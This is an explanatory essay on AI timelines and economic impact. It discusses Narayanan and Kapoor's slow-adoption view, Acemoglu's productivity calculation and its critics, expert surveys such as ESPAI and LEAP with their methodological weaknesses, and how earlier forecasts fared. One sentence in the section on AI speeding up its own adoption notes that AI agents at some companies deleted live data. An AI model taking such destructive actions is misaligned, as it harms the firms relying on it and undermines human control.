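Narayanan's forecast of slow benefits doesn't depend on any of these gaps. He and Kapoor set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, through the same gradual process as electricity and the internet. They call those technologies "normal" too, so they don't use the word to mean that AI's effects will be small. They describe this forecast as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

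The process has four stages, which the keynote illustrates with software and electricity.

| Stage | AI in software engineering | Electricity in factories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Models that can write code | The principles of electromagnetism |
| Products | Coding agents | Electrical equipment |
| Early adoption | Developers try casual "vibe coding", then learn more careful ways to work with agents | Owners swap the steam engine for electric power and keep the old layout |
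| Reorganisation | Hardly begun; perhaps each team will have its own custom software | Assembly lines, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws |

Faster progress in AI methods shortens only part of the wait for large benefits. Suppose that better methods take three years, products two, early adoption five and reorganisation twenty, one after another, for a total of thirty years. If AI research became so fast that the methods arrived immediately, the process would still take twenty-seven. These durations are invented and real stages overlap, but most of the wait would remain whenever reorganisation accounts for most of it.

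Electrification is the main historical example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else, they gained little. The large gains came after they realised that they could send electricity to each machine and so arrange the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan says this took 40 years. According to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, commercial electricity arrived in 1882 and most of the basic technology was in place by the early 1890s, yet electricity supplied only 5% of power in 1900. Its share reached 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930.

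Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. By contrast, the kind of office work AI can help with is already a large part of any rich economy. AI is also delivered over the existing internet, whereas electricity needed power stations and new machinery. History is therefore better evidence that reorganisation is slow than that it takes any particular number of decades.

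Software engineering offers the earliest test because developers adopted AI so quickly. In June, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) asked why the profession had survived. In the keynote's summary, they divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to customers who can hold someone responsible. AI is speeding up the writing, but that was only about a third of the work, so the gain is limited until the rest changes too. They also looked at companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure.

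This evidence fits slow reorganisation, but it can't show how slow it will be. Coding agents have been good enough to change how teams work for only a year or two, so a lack of reorganisation is to be expected whether the process will take five years or forty.

The keynote also answers the argument from self-improving AI. Narayanan distinguishes AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argues that none implies another. An AI company could automate a search for small improvements to its models without matching the creativity of the world's researchers. Even superintelligence would have to wait for processes such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. If AI designed a cure for a cancer at the start of 2028, patients outside the trials would get it between 2038 and 2043,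 unless regulators changed the rules or AI found a way to shorten the trials.

Narayanan agrees that AGI has arrived in one sense, because today's models could already transform the economy if people removed the obstacles to using them. These obstacles include unreliable output, old computer systems, regulation, and professional knowledge that nobody has written down. Removing them might take a couple of decades, with or without better models. Narayanan allows that the framework may fail after a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Someone who gives the AI Futures Project's forecast a 50% chance therefore can't use the slow adoption of electricity to dismiss the possibility of early benefits.

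### Why productivity may dip before it rises

Firms that adopt a technology such as AI also have to redesign their processes, clean up their data and retrain their staff, which costs money before it brings any return. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how this distorts economic statistics. Statisticians count the hours that go into this work but not most of the resulting improvement in how the firm is organised, because that improvement isn't sold.

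Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, 10 of them stop production work and redesign the firm around AI. The statistics show 90 units from 100 workers, a 10% fall in productivity. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, but this figure leaves out the 20 worker-years that made the gain possible. The statistics therefore understate the firm's productivity growth during the investment and overstate it afterwards. On a graph, measured productivity falls and then climbs past its starting point, forming a J shape.

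Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure. Official statistics could now be missing similar investment in AI, so weak productivity figures don't show either that AI has failed or that a surge is coming. A firm that spends two years on a useless AI project has the same 10% dip as one whose project later succeeds, and we can tell the two apart only from later results.

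### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu is more pessimistic, at least about the next ten years. The paper that produced the estimate of 0.7% over a decade is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of the economy to the productivity of the whole:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

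If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5%. *AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula into four factors, which makes it easier to see where each number comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | An estimate of which tasks language models can speed up, weighted by wages |
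| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | Industry data |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | The average of two trials of AI at work |

The first two inputs multiply to 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and the other two to a cost saving of 15.4%. Multiplying these results gives 0.71%, the figure in the 2024 draft. The published version lowers it to 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high because the trials covered easy tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Allowing for harder tasks brought the draft's estimate below 0.55%.

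Small disagreements about the inputs multiply. In the next table, each row changes only what it names and keeps Acemoglu's other values.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% |
| AI can help with 40% of tasks | 1.4% |
| Firms can profitably automate 50% of those | 1.5% |
| AI saves 50% of the labour cost | 1.3% |
| All three changes together | 5.7% |

No single change does much more than double the result, but together they multiply it by eight, so economists who accept the formula can reach very different answers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it in 2024 with inputs from a wider range of studies and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Their median of 0.68 points compounds to about 7% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post replying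 to the draft, calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points, as opposed to 0.71% over a decade, "a plausible estimate".

Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will take over. Goldman's economists estimated in 2023 that AI could automate about a quarter of current work, while Acemoglu's figure is 4.6%. Using Goldman's share with Acemoglu's cost saving raises the gain from 0.7% to 3.9%. Goldman also expects most displaced workers to find other productive jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the two forecasts for GDP, which also count extra investment. Goldman forecasts that widespread adoption would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years, while the midpoint of Acemoglu's estimates is 1.25%.

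The 23% is probably Acemoglu's weakest input. Computer vision systems often need cameras and custom training for each use, while a firm can subscribe to a language model for a small fraction of a salary. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) assumes that automation is profitable wherever AI can help. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's result to 3.1%. The paper also finds, from experiments with professionals, that each year of progress in models cuts the time a task takes by 8%. It estimates that productivity will rise by about 20% over the decade.

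With Acemoglu's values for the share of tasks and for labour's share of the cost, the formula gives a gain of only 11% even if labour on those tasks were free, so the 20% figure requires a wider range of tasks or a different measure of the saving. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and a gain of 20% of the economy's output would be a large change.

### What the formula leaves out

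Even with perfect inputs, the formula would measure only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI helps to develop a treatment for a disease that is now untreatable, the formula records no gain because there is no existing cost to reduce. Similarly, if AI speeds up research, the formula includes the savings on researchers' wages, which are a small part of the economy, but not the value of the extra discoveries.

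*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this its main objection, and criticises Acemoglu for dismissing the most important channels in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing power to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, doubling that rate would raise output by about an extra 10% over a decade, roughly fourteen times Acemoglu's gain. The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is. Acemoglu's omission may matter less over the next few years, because new discoveries also have to be turned into products and adopted, and organisations have to change to use them.

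The economists Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate slowly, even when they account for automated research. In their model of past automation, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. But the tasks that machines can't do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, still limit output.

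If AI did half of the economy's work for free, but every product still needed the other half in the same proportion, all the workers could move to that half and output would double. That half would then be the weak link, and output couldn't rise further until someone improved it too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with weak links in both production and research, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth in the model would be much faster if AI could soon do nearly everything, so the model doesn't settle the dispute over AGI.

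The economists whom Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed expect larger gains than Acemoglu does. In the rapid scenario, they forecast annual growth of 3.5%, about 1.5 percentage points above the baseline. That increase is some twenty times the 0.07 points that Acemoglu expects AI to add to productivity growth. The economy would double in 20 years at 3.5% growth, compared with 35 years at 2%. After 20 years, output would be about a third higher than at the slower rate.

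That would be a very large gain, but it is far below what some people in AI predict. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, which would double the economy in under three years. The economists were asked to assume the rapid scenario, so their lower figure doesn't come from doubting AI's abilities. They may be relying too much on the past, since people did most of the work in every economy they have studied.

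### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The strongest reply to the case for slow benefits is that AI can help with its own adoption. A capable AI worker could read a company's documents, learn its software, write code to link its old systems, and pass what it learned to thousands of copies of itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Theahura adds that AI could manage other AIs, which would remove the need to train human managers to do it. New firms could also organise around AI from the start and take customers from old firms that were slow to reorganise.

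Narayanan doubts that AI agents will be the "drop-in replacement" for workers that their developers promise, because that approach failed with electric power. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a "big gap between models and products", with adoption as a further stage. AI can do much of the technical work of adoption, such as connecting computer systems, but it can't license itself to practise medicine or accept legal liability for a mistake, and customers may take years to trust it. Unreliability adds to the delay. Narayanan says that agents can currently combine any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. Some companies that automated too quickly have already had agents delete live data.

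Part of this answer is political. When critics describe companies that AI owns and runs, Narayanan replies that such a future would be dystopian even if the AI were well behaved, and that governments should prevent it. This is a reason to keep adoption slow, but only weak evidence that it will stay slow, because a country or company that disagreed could move faster. The delay is likely to differ between industries. An online service run mostly by AI could win customers within a few years if it needed little equipment and no licence. Hospitals, power grids and drug companies face delays from safety rules, construction and trials, which more AI workers would only partly shorten.

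## What surveys of experts say, and how far they can be trusted

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Acemoglu have explained their reasoning in detail, but each represents the views of only a few people. Surveys show how common such views are among the thousands of others who build or study AI. The surveys' headline dates for human-level AI range from 2030 to 2164, and much of that range comes from who answered, when they answered and how the question was worded.

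### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, emails researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and asks when AI will reach various milestones. The table gives the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) and of FAOL (the same for every occupation). The 2016 figures are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

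| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Over roughly the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Part of the change could be because AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Still, it is hard to see what researchers could have learned in fourteen months to justify moving the FAOL date by 48 years, so they probably never had much confidence in the earlier dates.

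AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s, before ESPAI, in which the median respondent gave even odds of HLMI by 2040. That is earlier than ESPAI's 2047, but the older survey used an easier definition of HLMI, AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues attach that definition to ESPAI's 2023 results, which makes ESPAI's respondents seem to expect slower progress than they did.

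### Other groups, asked more recently

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly through its panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the public. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

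The two groups differed more about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

Other recent surveys have found much earlier dates for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 forecasting survey open to anyone. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates before a summit for their field.

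| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers in an open forecasting survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if most panellists agree by 2100 that it exists | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

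The safety leaders and the LEAP experts answered within three months of each other, so news about AI can't explain much of the 17-year gap between their forecasts. LEAP's condition doesn't explain it either, since removing it would make the panel's date even later. The definitions may differ somewhat, but the most likely explanation is that the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

LEAP also asked how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

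| Level by 2040 | Experts' average forecast | Superforecasters' average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, including a 35% chance that it will matter more. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). The comparison is rough because one set of figures is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

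The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so individuals' answers can be compared. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Most people changed their minds only a little, and average forecasts rose by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

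This scale counts harmful effects as well as good ones, so a disaster would also rate high. When the institute asked separately about AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years, about 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. More than two thirds of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### How thousands of answers become one year

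AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers. The curve rises from 0% now towards 100%, with one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it over time. For HLMI in 2023, AI Impacts averaged 1,714 such curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reached 50%.

An invented example with three respondents shows what averaging does. Ana gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben's answers are 6, 20 and 46 years. Carla, who is much more sceptical, gives 63, 200 and 464. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 fits all three closely:

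chance within t years = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

Here s is the number that stretches the curve, about 5.96 years for Ana, 11.9 for Ben and 119 for Carla.

| Time from now | Ana | Ben (the median) | Carla | Mean of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 50% | 21% | Under 1% | 24% |
| 20 years | 85% | 50% | 1% | 45% |
| 50 years | Over 99% | 92% | 7% | 66% |
| 100 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 21% | 73% |

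The mean curve reaches 50% after 23 years, close to Ben's 20. It takes 164 years to reach 80%, while Ben's curve takes 36. Once Ana and Ben are almost certain, any further rise in the mean comes almost entirely from Carla's curve, so one sceptic in three determines the later dates. The mean is also slightly higher than the median in the early years, because Ana's forecast raises it.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern in the real answers from 2023. The mean curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date reflects a large group of respondents who think full automation is very remote, and hardly anyone else would agree with it. Choosing the mean or the median makes little difference to the 50% dates, which most people quote.

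Averaging the years themselves would be far worse. Among respondents who named a year for a 90% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 100 years, but the mean was about a million years because a few of them entered enormous numbers.

The gamma curve also distorts the answers somewhat, since a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the combined result barely changed.

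The narrow band around the average on ESPAI's charts shows how precisely the survey measures that average. A more common mistake is to take it as a sign that researchers agree, but a band wide enough to hold 95% of their individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### What the wording does to the answer

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name a year for a given probability and the other half to name a probability for a given year. It assigns people to the two groups at random, so their views should be the same on average. These are the median answers from 2023:

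| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability put it 40 years away. The date moved by 20 years because of a change in wording that should have made no difference. That is more than it shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The published date of 2047 falls between the two because AI Impacts combines both groups' answers.

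Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) has an even larger effect, making the forecast date 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 104 years later in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues report both dates, but other writers tend to pick one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

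Adamczewski therefore treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combined the answers with equal weight. Using medians, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the answers makes it harder to quote only the convenient date, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, and different weights would give a different year. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year.

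LEAP's questions have a different weakness, because they often ask panellists to predict the panel's own future answers. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though none of them expected most of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report in November 2025 after a critic pointed this out.

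The AGI question in the eighth wave asked for the chance that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability. However, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone in two ways. The main text sets the bar at a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone who answered with the footnote's higher bar in mind would probably have given a later date.

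### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. Enough did to keep random error small, about 2.4 percentage points either way for the HLMI question, but a large sample can't correct for a difference between those who answer and those who don't. Suppose half of the respondents think HLMI is more likely than not by 2047, but only 35% of the others do. The share among all the researchers contacted would then be about 37%.

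AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* argues that 15% is a normal or even high response rate for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but also that about 10% could be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders, and told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join or stay away. Ninety-five percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

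AI Impacts also looked up details about people who hadn't responded. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Correcting for that group's lower response rate would move the date earlier, whereas critics usually suspect that a correction would move it later.

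The strongest of these checks concerns extinction risk, not dates. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5% median risk as everyone else, so activists can't have produced that figure. The *FAQ* reports no such check for HLMI or FAOL. People who find forecasting AGI pointless may well be less willing to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey, and they may also expect AGI later.

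In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to ESPAI's whole approach because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey of 4,260 researchers asked mostly about attitudes. In it, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed.

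AI Impacts replies that this survey had a response rate of only 4%, against ESPAI's 15%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% counts only people who ticked a consent box and finished the survey, while the 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question. Counting everyone who started would raise the 4% to 7.6%, about half of ESPAI's rate. The attitude question also tells us less about timing than ESPAI's questions do, because O'Donovan and colleagues gave no definition of AGI and no date. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2200 could both call it inevitable.

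They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question was only about current methods, so someone who expects a new method to produce AGI next year could have given the same answer. Even so, the result is often cited as evidence that AGI is far off.

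Whom a survey invites probably affects its results more than who replies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reported that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff work with its strongest models, so they may know something that others don't. But they also chose to work there, and many would gain if they are right.

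The safety leaders' forecast has a similar problem, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to make a career of AI safety. Those who worry mainly about the harms of today's AI are also unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. About half of the 59 leaders gave a year between 2032 and 2037 as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, while the middle half of ESPAI's respondents put full automation anywhere from about 2045 to after 2120. When people join a group partly because they share a view, their agreement adds little evidence for it. The view may still be right, since those who have studied a question longest may understand it best.

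National security professionals also expect AGI soon, though they have no obvious reason to favour early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the 111 respondents to its September survey expect AGI-like systems within a few years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Few respondents are likely to have inside knowledge of AI research, so their answers may mostly reflect what they have heard from AI companies and the press.

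### How old the answers are

Surveys of researchers can take so long to publish that the answers are out of date when they appear. Researchers answered the 2023 ESPAI in October 2023. The first version of the paper came out three months later, but the journal version took about two years. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026.

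On METR's trend, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, so it grows more than twentyfold in 20 months. Someone who read in March 2026 that half of AI researchers think AGI is inevitable was reading answers those researchers gave before they had used the coding agents of 2025.

LEAP publishes much faster, but even its eighth wave is now almost seven months old. At METR's rate, time horizons would have tripled since that wave closed. The panel also answered before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as in the past. Experts may have changed their forecasts since then, as they did after ChatGPT, but the May answers can't show by how much.

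### Opinion as evidence

Surveys can test claims about what experts believe, and the 2023 ESPAI refutes two common ones: that AI researchers agree AGI is near, and that no serious researcher expects it soon. Among researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away. About 15% gave a date within seven years, or by 2030, and about 15% gave one at least 50 years away.

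AI Impacts itself says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and points out that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. It still defends asking researchers for forecasts, because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the stated guesses of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of decision-makers.

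Combining many guesses helps only when the errors are independent. If some researchers are too optimistic about robots and others too pessimistic about language models, their mistakes partly cancel out. If they have all seen the same products and read the same papers, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them won't correct the error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found some evidence of a shared error. AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and superforecasters had done worse. This is a reason to treat their later dates for AGI with some caution, although underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that they are underestimating progress towards AGI.

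Surveys are more reliable about what people want now, and those preferences can affect AGI timelines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows or stops that development.

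## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have usually set dates too early for AGI, or for AI taking over a whole kind of work, but they have usually underestimated how well AI would do on a particular test within a few years. People who expect AGI soon cite the underestimates and sceptics cite the early dates, so the record can support either side only once the two types of forecast are separated.

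### Deadlines that AI missed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 review. Both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and the experts' dates looked no different from those in failed predictions. If people in every decade put AGI about twenty years away, their dates probably don't reflect much knowledge of how close it is. But this doesn't show that today's dates are wrong, because until a technology arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed was wrong.

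Company leaders have recently made claims with much shorter deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and had settled five by mid-August. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The first four rows below list the failed predictions, including one by a researcher, Geoffrey Hinton.

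| Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI will make radiologists obsolete, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
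| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" will emerge | Early 2027 | Open |

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) compares this prediction with other leaders' dates, including Musk's next one, the end of 2026.

Some claims are too vague to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes Altman's prediction of "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon", which could never clearly fail because it sets no date. The institute asked its panel, LEAP, the more precise question of when there will be three companies worth at least $10 billion each with no more than five full-time employees each. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this will happen by the end of 2032.

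Anthropic's forecast is the most important one still unresolved. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. An earlier essay by Amodei described such a system as able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

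Ryan Greenblatt made Anthropic's forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI could fully automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research at almost any one company, and the vast majority of office work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%.

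Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for Anthropic's forecast to be right. By September, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take Anthropic's staff many months, and by December it would do virtually all of the research engineering. The public evidence falls well short of this. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most of OpenAI's in-house tasks of four to eight hours, although Anthropic may be further ahead.

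Greenblatt's main argument also relied on a forecast that was too slow. It used METR's trend to project that the 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. The 6% estimate, now a year old, is therefore partly out of date, although Anthropic's deadline still looks unlikely to be met.

A prediction can also come true without meaning much, as Amodei's claim about code shows. Redwood Research notes that in autumn 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

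### Progress that came sooner than expected

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, as well as human-level AI. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the narrow milestones by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the same survey and called the researchers' overall view of progress "just right".

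Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

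The score reflects how well the researchers judged the overall pace more than how well they judged which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. AI reached six of the 24 milestones that the researchers thought it probably wouldn't reach by then, including writing good Python code. They had given a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds within six years, but it had not. Levermore's method rounds most forecasts down, so it makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

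Later forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checks forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts in AI or other fields. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
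| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and all four errors were in the same direction. Together, these errors are stronger evidence than a single surprise of this size, which would prove little because events with a 9% chance do happen.

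LEAP's panellists made the same mistake, and some of the progress they predicted came years sooner than they expected. Todd, a panel member, compared several of the panel's forecasts with results up to October.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
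| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5 hours; median member of the public: 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

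METR published the new time-horizon result three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute had told panellists that the best model so far had a horizon of 1.5 hours.

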